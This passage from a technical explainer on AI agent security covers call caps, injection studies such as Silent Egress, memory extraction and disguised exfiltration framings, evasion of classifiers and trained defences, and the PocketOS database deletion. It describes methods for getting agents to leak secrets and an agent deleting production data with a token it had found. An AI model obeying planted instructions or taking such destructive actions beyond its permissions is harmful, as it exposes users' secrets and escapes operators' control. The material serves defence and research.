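The agent may need something the host has deleted. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping, deleting and compressing old results on 12 tasks with three tool steps each, using one model from each of two providers. In one version of the experiment, later results repeated the facts from earlier ones, so deletion lost nothing important. Keeping everything cost 22% to 36% more than deleting old results, and 21% to 30% more than compressing them.

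In the other version, each result contained a different fact that the agent needed at the end. With deletion, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks on each provider. With compression, it completed 10 on one provider and 11 on the other, and with the full history it completed at least 10 on both. Compression saved nearly as much as deletion, with little or no loss of utility. It should save more in longer sessions, where the repeated material makes up more of the bill.

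These tasks suited compression well because they involved work such as adding numbers or sorting labels, and ordinary code on the host could extract the necessary facts without another model call. It is much harder to write code that identifies which sentence of an arbitrary web page will matter ten steps later.

Anthropic already offers developers both approaches. Its deletion feature removes the oldest tool results first, keeps the three most recent by default and leaves a placeholder for each one removed. Developers can exempt particular tools, and Claude can save notes to a file before the deletion. With compaction, Claude replaces the whole history with a summary. Anthropic advises against relying on compaction for tasks that need precise recall of early details or exact values for many variables.

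Deleting tool results changes an early part of the request, so the cached version no longer matches and the provider has to process the rest again at a higher price. Anthropic therefore recommends deleting a large amount at once.

The default threshold of 100,000 tokens is also too high to offer much protection against denial of wallet. With *P* = *T* = 1,000, the prompt reaches 100,000 tokens only at the 100th model call, by which time the model has processed 5.05 million tokens in total. A developer who wants to control costs through deletion would have to set a lower threshold.

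Some tool results don't need to enter the history. With Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, Claude writes a script that calls several tools in a sandbox, and the intermediate results stay there.

### Who should set the limit

Zhang and colleagues argue that the host has to control what tools return to the model. A tool server has access only to its own calls, and a model provider can see the tokens but doesn't know whether the task still needs them. The host has the task and the budget, and it controls whether another call is made.

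They reported the problem to the model providers Mistral and Groq, to the agent frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex, and to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK, a library for building MCP software. The SDK maintainers closed the report, replying that the host application is responsible for limiting how results return to the model's context and that their library doesn't put results there. The other four were still reviewing their reports when the paper appeared.

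The maintainers agree with the paper about where the control belongs, but they leave each host's developer to build one. The frameworks may be a better place for a default control, since they supply the loop that puts tool results back into the context.

The Model Context Protocol specification gives host developers little guidance on costly tool results. Its security requirements don't limit the size of a result or the cost of keeping it. They do require servers to apply a rate limit, but that offers no protection when an attacker controls the server.

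Zhang and colleagues also audited the code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories of MCP servers and connection software. They confirmed at least one relevant safeguard in 17 (18%). Only one repository limited cost, and none had all four kinds of gate. Seven had a confirmed rate limit, although the protocol requires servers to have one. Some operators may set limits in their deployment settings, which the audit could not detect. The audit also did not cover hosts, so it can't show how many lack the gates the paper recommends.

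## Attacks that fit inside a call limit

A cap on calls works well against denial of wallet because the bill grows with every extra turn. Many other attacks need only a few calls, so a cap high enough for the agent's normal work won't stop them.

### What a cap guarantees

If the host allows at most *N* calls, and no single call can do more than *h* of harm, then:

total harm ≤ *N* · *h*

The cap sets *N*. The value of *h* depends on the agent's tools and permissions, and it can vary enormously:

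| The worst one call can do | Worst case with a cap of 20 | Worst case with a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expose one contact | 20 contacts | 1 contact |
| Export 10,000 customer rows | 200,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
| Delete the only copy of a database | the whole database | the whole database |
| Leak a password | the password | the password |

A call limit is useful when each call does a little harm and the harm adds up, as with spam or the deletion of files that the team can restore. Halving the limit then halves the worst case. The limit is nearly useless when one call can empty an account, delete a database or leak a key. An agent that pays bills must be able to make at least one payment, so the developer can't set the limit below one without taking the tool away.

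Separate caps for each tool give a tighter bound. Suppose a lookup exposes one row and an export exposes 10,000. If the host allows 20 calls but only one export, the worst case falls from 200,000 rows to 10,019. The developer can also lower *h* by capping the size of each export. At 100 rows per export, 20 exports expose 2,000 rows. A size cap does little to protect passwords, though, because a password is shorter than almost any useful argument.

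Both numbers are easy to get wrong. If an agent sends an attacker a key in four pieces, the first three may be worthless alone, but the fourth completes the key. So *h* has to be the worst a call can do given everything the agent has already sent. *N* has to cover the whole period of interest, because a cap of 20 calls per user request allows 20,000 calls over 1,000 requests.

### A leak that needs one web request

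In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often a web page could get an agent to leak a secret. Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link in the conversation, so text from the page enters the model's context even if the user never sees it. The researchers planted instructions in such pages and put sensitive data, such as an access key, in the agent's context. The user always asked for a summary of the page. A server acting as the attacker recorded what the agent sent.

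The study had 480 attack runs, all on one small model, Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers varied three things:

- where the instructions sat (the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link)
- whether the link led straight to the page or through redirects
- whether the instructions asked for the secret whole or in four pieces

That makes 16 combinations, with 30 runs of each.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). When the instructions asked for the whole secret, it contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs, and the first request contained sensitive data in 232 of them. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, it never contacted the server.

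In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user was harmless and gave no sign of the leak, so a developer who screened only the final answer would have missed nearly all of them. A call cap would have stopped the attacks only if it allowed no calls at all.

### The same secret in four requests

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. At least one request reached the attacker's server in 185 of 240 runs (77%), compared with 99% when the secret was sent whole. The model had to follow longer instructions and keep track of the pieces over several calls, which gave it more chances to fail. The drop was largest, from 29 of 30 runs to 18, when the instructions were in the page's description and the link led straight to the page.

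Even the 77% figure probably overstates the attacker's success, because a run counted as successful after a single request. Lan and colleagues define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrive, but do not report it.

Attackers use splitting to get past filters that inspect each request separately. The researchers report that the first request contained recognizable sensitive data in 26% of split attacks, down from 97%. The 26% figure may be unreliable, because they also report 16% for the first three requests together. Under their definition, the figure for three requests can't be lower, since any leak in the first request is also a leak in the first three.

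Four requests fit inside most call caps. A cap of three would block the last piece, but the attacker could go back to asking for the whole secret at once, which worked more often. The host has to compare requests with one another to recognize the pieces.

### Prompt wording, allowlists and filters

Lan and colleagues also compared several defences, with 30 runs for each. They used only the attack that sends the whole secret, with the instructions in the body of the page.

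| Defence | Agent tried to send the secret | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt and tags together | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious web addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
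| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist gives the clearest result. The agent tried to leak the secret every time, and the host blocked every attempt because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list. An allowlist checks only where a request is going, so splitting or disguising the secret doesn't help the attacker. But the researchers deliberately chose a domain that no reasonable allowlist would include. They note that a real attacker could use a compromised site that is on the list, or a trusted site that forwards requests elsewhere.

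The zeros for the last two filters are weaker evidence than they look. Attempts fell from 100% to 23% and 0%, even though these filters inspect a request after the model has written it and so shouldn't change how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values while the filter is on, but they describe no way for the model to detect the filter. Something else may have differed between the runs.

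The comparison also leaves out the split attack, the attack most likely to get past a filter. The filter for random-looking values skips values of ten characters or fewer, so it would pass the four-character pieces in the paper's example.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the setup favoured the attacker. The secret was in plain view in the context, the agent's standing instructions covered little beyond the format of tool calls, and the host passed on web text without cleaning it. On the other hand, the planted instructions were simple, and the researchers argue that more capable models might follow them more reliably, though they didn't test any. The low attack success rate that Gray Swan measured for Claude Opus 5 suggests that at least some newer models resist far better, although that was a different test. So 88% is a poor estimate of the risk in current products. The allowlist result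 should apply to them better, because the host enforces the list whatever the model does.

### Caps that restart with every request

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent frameworks typically allow 5 to 20 tool calls per user request. It studies an attack that stays under such a cap and continues when the user makes another request.

The target is the agent's long-term memory, a database of user information that persists between conversations. Providers keep each user's memory separate, so one customer can't ask the agent about another. But agents often put remembered details into tool-call arguments. An agent booking a medical appointment, for example, may include the patient's health conditions. In the study, a malicious tool returned results that led the agent to call it again and share more memories each time.

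In the main tests, each cycle of the attack lasted five rounds, and each memory search returned three records. Five calls carrying three new records each would expose 15 of the 200 records in the test memory, so the attacker needed many cycles. To get them, the attacker used the tool's results to leave instructions in the agent's memory. These could restart the attack during later requests unrelated to the tool, and each new request came with a fresh allowance of calls.

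These are the results for an agent running GPT-5-mini:

| Requests that called for the malicious tool | Other requests | Records extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | 80% |
| 1 | ordinary requests in the same conversation | 14% |
| 5 | ordinary requests in the same conversations | 25% |
| 20 | ordinary requests in the same conversations | 47% |
| 1 | 200 ordinary requests in new conversations | 76.5% |

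Gao and colleagues describe the 80% result as having unlimited triggers. A trigger is a user request that calls for the malicious tool. The gap between 47% and 80% mostly reflects how often triggers occurred. It doesn't measure the effect of a call cap, because the attack used five-round cycles in both settings.

The last row is the most worrying for a developer who relies on a per-request cap, because the user called for the tool only once. The test made this easier for the attacker, since the later requests were about the same everyday subject as the planted instructions and the agent was therefore likely to retrieve those instructions from memory. When the requests were less closely related, extraction fell to 42%.

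The researchers also tried the attack on two commercial agent platforms, Dify and Coze, using their own test data. It extracted 29.5% to 67.5% of the records, depending on the platform and setting.

The cap slowed the attack by limiting how much the tool could extract from one request, which matters most for a tool that users seldom need. It also made careless attacks easy to notice, because the framework stops a run that reaches the cap and returns an error. When Gao and colleagues adapted three older extraction methods to this setting, the agent properly answered none of the users' requests. Their own attack stops before the cap and tells the agent to give a normal reply, but the agent still failed to answer 38.5% of requests properly in the 200-request test. A developer who logs failed runs by tool would have a good chance of noticing.

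A cap that carries over between requests would slow the attack further. If the host allowed this tool ten calls a day, with three records per call, extracting all 200 records would take at least seven days. The same cap would also restrict a popular, legitimate tool.

Content-level defences reduced the leak without stopping it. With 200 triggers, a prompt forbidding the agent to send private data lowered extraction from 80% to 32.5%, and a second model that screened the tool's results lowered it to 54%. Gao and colleagues recommend restricting each tool to the memories it needs, but didn't test this. A weather tool could then receive the user's city but not a medical record, no matter how many times the agent called it.

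### A company's database, deleted in one call

An agent can do severe damage in one call, even without an attacker. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote that the agent deleted the database and its backups "in a single API call" to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds.

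The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and the company hadn't realized that the token allowed this. The Verge cautions that some of these details come from the agent's own account.

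TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

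A coding agent routinely makes dozens of calls in one task, so no practical cap would have stopped this deletion. In the bound, *h* for PocketOS was its entire database. A token that worked only in staging would have kept the agent away from the live data, and a confirmation step would have given a person the chance to refuse. Backups stored elsewhere wouldn't have prevented the deletion but would have made it much less harmful.

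### What security researchers expect from rate limits

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, tested attacks on four agents that operate a web browser. In one demonstration, an image contained hidden text instructing an agent to keep refreshing a page until more content appeared, and the agent reloaded it for several minutes until it crashed. A limit on reloads would have stopped this sooner. In another, an agent used the user's Twitter account to post a confession to stealing money. A rate limit would not have prevented this because it took only one post.

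The researchers say rate limiting "may not prevent a single high-impact action" but makes abuse harder to sustain and helps expose loops. They suggest matching the limit to the task. A request to summarize a page would come with a small allowance, and the host would interrupt an agent that started posting comments or visiting unrelated sites. That would lower *N* for simple tasks, but it would also interrupt some legitimate work, since nobody knows in advance how many steps an open-ended task will take. The leak that Lan and colleagues tested needed only one request during this kind of task.

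The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, takes a similar position in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which covers agents that have more tools, permissions or autonomy than they need. It recommends preventing harm by removing unnecessary tools, narrowing permissions and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. It lists rate limiting separately, with monitoring, among measures that "will not prevent Excessive Agency, but can limit the level of damage caused."

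In OWASP's example, an attacker plants a message that gets an email-summarizing assistant to search the user's inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The assistant can't forward anything if its email tool can only read messages. A rate limit on sending would reduce the damage if the assistant forwarded messages one by one, but would help much less if it put everything it found into a single email.

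Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the new edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks, published on August 4, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the recommended measures include giving agents fewer tools, with narrower functions and permissions. The magazine mentions request quotas only under unbounded consumption, a separate risk that covers runaway costs and overloaded services.

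The 2025 entry gives a specific reason to limit rates anyway: slowing an agent down leaves more time to notice that something is wrong. With a token bucket of size *B* and refill rate *r*, and a team that notices the problem after time *T*, the earlier formula gives:

harm before anyone notices ≤ (*B* + *rT*) · *h*

If a limit starts with five permits and adds one per minute, an agent that deletes one file per call can delete at most 35 files before its team notices half an hour later. At PocketOS, the first permitted call would have deleted everything, and faster monitoring could only have alerted the company sooner.

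## Instructions hidden in tool results, and how results are screened

If one permitted call can do all the damage, it makes sense to screen what the model reads before it proposes that call. The host can mark, filter, rewrite or shorten a tool result before passing it to the model, and the model's developer can train the model to ignore instructions planted in the result. These defences stop many simple attacks, but attackers who study a defence and adapt to it get through far more often.

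### How a planted note changes the next call

Reco, a security company, planted a fake "internal routing note" in a sales record and had a customer-management agent running Anthropic's Claude Fable read it. The attack went roughly like this:

1. The user asks for a follow-up message to a sales lead.
2. The agent reads the lead's record, and the host adds the record to the model's context.
3. The record contains the planted note, which directs the agent to look up a different company's deals.
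4. The model works out its next output from everything in the context, including the note. It proposes a call to `query_opportunities` with the other company's name as the argument.

The note only makes one particular call more likely, and no part of the host executes it. The agent had standing instructions to treat record fields as data and never to follow instructions in them, but it made the query anyway. It gave the user a helpful-sounding reason for the query, which was to avoid interfering with an existing deal.

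The call itself looks harmless, since an agent that drafts sales messages might well search for deals.

### Why labels do not settle the matter

In March 2026, Ye and colleagues proposed that injection works through role confusion, meaning that models judge who wrote a text more by its style than by its label. To build their probes, the researchers wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in the labels for five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels.

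They then ran the probes on 200 real conversations in four open models. When they relabeled the users' messages as tool output, the probes still classified them as user text. The average probability for "user" stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability for "tool output" never exceeded 20%.

An attacker can also imitate the model's own reasoning. In one test, an agent had to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attacks on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning that justified the upload, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

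In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications such as the user's green shirt worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%). When another model rephrased the forged reasoning but kept its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. This is the study's best evidence that style causes the confusion.

User commands have no uniform style to remove, so for ordinary injections the researchers put one command inside 212 different framings. About a quarter of the framings simply claimed that the text came from the user. When the framings were ranked by how strongly the command registered as user text, the top 5% all made this claim. The rise in attack success from 2% to 70% comes from this experiment. It is a correlation, and the framings also differed in other ways, but it held even among framings that made the same claim.

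The probes need access to a model's internals. The four models also had only 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate roles better. But the study explains how a model can follow instructions in a piece of text even when that text is correctly labeled.

### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead designed attacks for each of the 12 defences they tested. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences were against prompt injection and two were against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules.

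Their automated attacks run in a loop. A program generates hostile texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to improve the next batch. In one version, an LLM keeps modifying the most successful texts. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | over 95% |
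| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore embedded instructions | 96% |

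These rates measure success after a long search, so they don't estimate the danger of a single hostile email. The attackers also had unusual advantages. For example, the search against the classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which someone who plants text on a web page would not normally see. An attacker can get these scores by downloading the same classifier and practising on it. In a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

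### Delimiters and warnings

The developer can put delimiters around each tool result and add a warning that the marked text is data. This takes little compute and removes nothing the task needs, but it also leaves every planted instruction in the model's input.

Nasr and colleagues found success rates as low as 1% when they ran AgentDojo's standard attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. One text that got past Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's actions as a validation step required before the agent could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the model carries out the attacker's actions as part of fulfilling that request.

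Human attackers found 265 successful injections against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. Delimiters alone made no difference in Lan and colleagues' test of web pages designed to steal secrets.

### Classifiers

A classifier takes a tool result and returns a label or a score. If the score is above some threshold, the host withholds the result or stops the agent. Three of the four classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested are small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. (Google's Model Armor is proprietary.)

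Screening classifiers fail when the planted text looks like ordinary office business. One text that got past the Protect AI classifier was written as a company policy requiring the agent to log any rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain tracking file. It contained no command to ignore the model's instructions. A person unfamiliar with the company might well accept it too.

Other detectors test how the text affects a model. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key. Nasr and colleagues evaded it with text that redefined the task in plausible terms. MELON runs the agent again, replacing the user's request with a request to summarize the tool results. If the agent proposes the same tool calls, the results probably prompted them. The attackers evaded MELON by adding a note that told the model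 to disregard the planted instructions if it was writing a summary.

Developers can combine a classifier with a model that resists injected instructions. If the classifier misses 10% of attacks and the model follows 2% of those it reads, 0.2% of attacks succeed, as long as the two fail independently. But an adaptive attacker looks for text that gets past both, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of several classifiers. They still recommend classifiers as one part of a defence, because classifiers block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to deploy.

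### Legitimate results that contain instructions

Tool results often contain harmless instructions. For example, a software manual may list commands to run, or a manager may ask for a report by Friday in an email. Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow these instructions, as in "set this up the way the manual describes". A classifier that receives only the text of the tool result has no information about what the user asked for.

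Because injections are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can flag mostly harmless results. Suppose that one in 10,000 results contains an injection, and a classifier catches 90% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless results. In 10,000 results, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and, most of the time, the one injection. If the host asks the user about each flagged result, the user will soon learn to click "allow". Raising the classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more injections through.

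In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) added a commercial content filter to two coding agents. The filter triggered on only one of the nine tests meant for it. It also wrongly flagged another security tool, which scans add-ons for malicious content, as a prompt injection, and this broke the scanning workflow. Gore had to switch the filter off outside its own tests and eventually dropped it. These basic checks of one product are weak evidence about filters in general, but a tool that handles descriptions of attacks seems likely to cause false alarms.

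### Removing, rewriting and extracting

The host can remove the suspicious parts of a result instead of rejecting all of it. Ordinary code can strip comments and invisible text from a web page without judging what they say. This would have removed the hidden text in Greshake and colleagues' attack on Bing Chat, but it doesn't remove instructions in the visible text. The host has to find those first, and it can make the same errors as a classifier. A false alarm does less damage than it would if the host rejected the whole result, because the agent loses a sentence instead of the page. But the missing sentence might be the one the user needed, and the agent may not know that it is gone.

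The host can also have a second model rewrite the result in neutral language. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, rephrasing cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%, which suggests that rewriting could work against forged reasoning. The experiment is weaker evidence that rewriting works against ordinary injections, because an instruction such as "the file must be deleted first" can keep its meaning in any style. The second model also reads the hostile text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it. A rewrite can also alter a quotation, a line of code or an account number.

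Extracting typed fields is much stricter. The bill from the earlier example goes in, and this comes out:

```json
{ "recipient": "ACCOUNT-A", "amount": 100 }
```

The host's code accepts the extraction step's output only if the amount is a number and the recipient has the format of an account number. A sentence telling the agent to forward the user's email can't fit in either field, so the main model never reads it. This holds even if the extraction step uses an LLM and the attack fools it.

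However, typed fields don't stop within-tool hijacking, because account B fits the recipient field as well as account A does. The protection also weakens with every field that accepts free text, such as a subject line or a summary. Extraction suits bills, weather reports and flight times, but it's of little use when the user asks what a long email says or wants the agent to follow a manual.

### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

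Training changes the model and leaves the tool result as it is. The developer collects documents that contain injections and rewards the model for carrying out the user's task instead of following them. The agent's developer then has nothing extra to run when the agent is in use, and the model can take the user's request into account in a way that a separate classifier can't.

Training a model to ignore instructions in tool results fails when the model has learned to recognize the training attacks rather than the source of the text. Meta SecAlign, a model trained in this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo before Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. Another trained defence, StruQ, failed in every case they tried. In most of these attacks, the hostile text was written to look like instructions from the system's developer, as the theory of role confusion would predict.

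Ye and colleagues add that a model that learns to resist data theft by treating uploads as dangerous will also hesitate when the user wants to upload something. More attack examples make the model more hesitant about that kind of request, whoever makes it.

### The same leak in different words

In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim measured how much the wording of an injection matters. Their agent had to summarize a web page while holding a secret token that it was allowed to send only to one trusted server. For each attack, the researchers ran the agent on a clean page and a poisoned one, and counted a success only if it leaked the token on the poisoned page but not on the clean one. The token was fake, and the tools only recorded their arguments.

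They started with ten common types of injection, such as direct commands, hidden HTML and fake policies. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 runs. Then they disguised the same leak as a routine part of the job:

| How the page presents the leak | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to send the data | 0% | 0% |
| The token is a required login field | 0% | 85% |
| The token is a signature that verifies the summary | 100% | 100% |
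| The token is a configuration value | 100% | 0% |
| The attacker's server has a name like the trusted one's | 70% | 100% |

Across all eight disguises, GPT-4o leaked in 40% of runs. Four of the other five models also leaked much more often with disguised injections than with ordinary ones. The fifth, Mistral 7B, leaked in about a quarter of runs with either kind.

GPT-4o seems to have treated the signature as part of writing a summary, rather than weighing the secret against its rules and deciding wrongly. When Rahman and Kim removed the confidentiality rule, the disguised attacks succeeded in 38.1% of runs, compared with 31.9% with the rule in place. That gap is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same test.

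#### How hard it is to find a working disguise

Rahman and Kim rewrote the signature page in five ways and tried each ten times. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. They calculate that an attacker who picks three of these wordings at random has a 96% chance that at least one will work.

The 96% success rate for three random picks depends heavily on which page is rewritten. The published figures fit five wordings, of which two always worked, one worked 60% of the time and two never worked, so almost any three include one that always worked. Five rewrites of the configuration page did much worse, with a maximum of 70% and an average of 14%, so four of the five never worked. Three random picks from those would succeed only about 42% of the time (3/5 × 0.7).

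Inventing a new disguise was harder still. The researchers wrote 13 new pages, and none worked in 130 runs. But when they added some of the same ideas to the signature page that already worked, one idea reached a 60% success rate. An attacker who obtains one working page can therefore adapt it for further attacks.

#### Which defences closed the gap

A separate model, used only to look for instructions to disclose or transmit a secret, flagged all 80 disguised pages and none of the clean ones. This is a best case, because the researchers told the model what to look for and the attackers hadn't adapted to the screening. Still, it shows that a model can miss an attack while working on another task and catch the same attack when asked to look for it.

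A longer rule also helped. When it forbade the agent to sign, encode, log or send the token "in any form", none of 120 attacks succeeded. Without those three words, 39 of 80 succeeded. A developer would have little warning that the phrase mattered so much.

The disguised attacks on an agent running Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 21.2% of runs with no defence, 38.8% when the page arrived in a separate input channel, and 32.5% with SecAlign, an earlier defence in the same family as Meta SecAlign. These differences are too close to the normal variation between runs to rank the three setups. SecAlign did work on the kind of attack it was trained for, cutting successes from 20 of 20 to none.

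Two defences brought the rate to zero without having to recognize the attack. One was an allowlist of destinations. The other split the work between a model that plans without seeing the page and a model that reads the page without access to the secret.

A filter that searched each outgoing request for the secret did worse. GPT-4o got past it by writing the secret backwards, following an instruction on the page. An improved filter that could undo several encodings still missed secrets encoded with ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet.

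The agent made only one decision per run, and the models are old, so the percentages don't describe agents in late 2026. Even at the time of the test, the ChatGPT product resisted all 48 attempts, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. Even for newer agents, though, a score of zero on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how they would handle the same attacks in other words.

### Injection rates of recent models

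OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, so 2.87% succeeded, and 99.99% of direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). GPT-5.6 also did worse against indirect injections in the August results. Its Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, while the Terra and Luna versions failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks (TechRepublic, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*).

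When adaptive attackers targeted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a coding agent, their success rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied (2026) takes these figures from Fable 5's system card, the safety document published with a model's release. In a later system card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injections.

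The success rate of injection attempts can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The laboratories also use different tests, so a lower percentage from one company doesn't mean that its model is safer. VentureBeat's comparison lists an external benchmark, an automated attack tool and 129 browser environments for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and an internal test of connectors for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

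Public competitions put different models through the same test. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. In a November 2026 challenge in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's competitions collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so these rates don't measure injections alone.

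A low attack success rate also depends on who carried out the attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test in which Anthropic's coding agent had an attack success rate of 0.00%. It reports that one researcher's tailored attack later succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

### How attempts add up

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Therefore:

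chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Making the model ten times more resistant means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That helps if attempts are expensive, but sending another email costs almost nothing.

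If Claude Fable 5's 0.41% is a rate per attempt, for instance, 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time.

Real injection attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases after ten attempts and 63% after 100, whereas independent attempts would have given 38% and 99%. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, independence would make success nearly certain after 200 attempts, but the published figure is 78.6% (57.1% with extra safeguards).

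The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in half of the tasks and no chance in the rest. The average is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts. The true figure is 50%, because attacks on the other half never succeed. Whenever *p* varies between tasks in this way, using the average in the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts on one task.

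An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because *p* then rises from one attempt to the next. Nasr and colleagues' attacks use a loop that learns in this way.

### Limiting attempts

A fallible filter works better if the attacker can't keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, the attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

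The host can use the filter's own alarms to cut attempts short. Suppose that each message from an attacker succeeds with probability *p*, sets off the filter and fails with probability *q*, and otherwise does nothing. If the host blocks the sender after the first alarm, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is:

*p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)²*p* + … = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

With *p* = 1% and *q* = 90%, this is 1.1%, no matter how many messages the attacker is willing to send. But a false alarm now blocks a legitimate sender, who might be a customer.

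A cap on the calls in one session doesn't limit how many injections an attacker can try. Each piece of hostile text that reaches the model is an attempt, and one call that lists an inbox can return 50 emails, each with a different injection. An attacker who fails in today's session can also send another email tomorrow, when the count has reset.

The attacker can also reach many agents at once. If 1,000 people's agents each make a single call to fetch a poisoned page, and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying the instructions in it, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

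Many attempts never reach the victim's system, because attackers can practise on their own copy of an agent, or on a different model, and use only what works. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks on one model also work on others. After this practice, an attacker may need only one attempt against the victim.

To limit attempts, the host therefore has to count suspicious results by source, such as a sender or a web domain, across sessions and users. Attackers can still change their address. In the example with *p* = 1% and *q* = 90%, an attacker with 100 addresses that the host can't link to one another has a 67% chance of success.

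## Checking the arguments of each call

Some injections will get past any screening of tool results, so the host also needs to check each proposed call before running it. It can check that the arguments have the right form, that their values are within set limits, that the receiving program will handle them safely, and that the user authorised those values for this task. Only the last check reliably distinguishes a payment to the account the user authorised from the same payment to another account.

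### Form and permitted values

A developer can describe acceptable arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation that tools in the Model Context Protocol already use to declare their inputs. This schema would suit the payment tool from the bill example:

```json
{ "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "recipient": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^ACCOUNT-[A-Z]$" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 500 }
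  },
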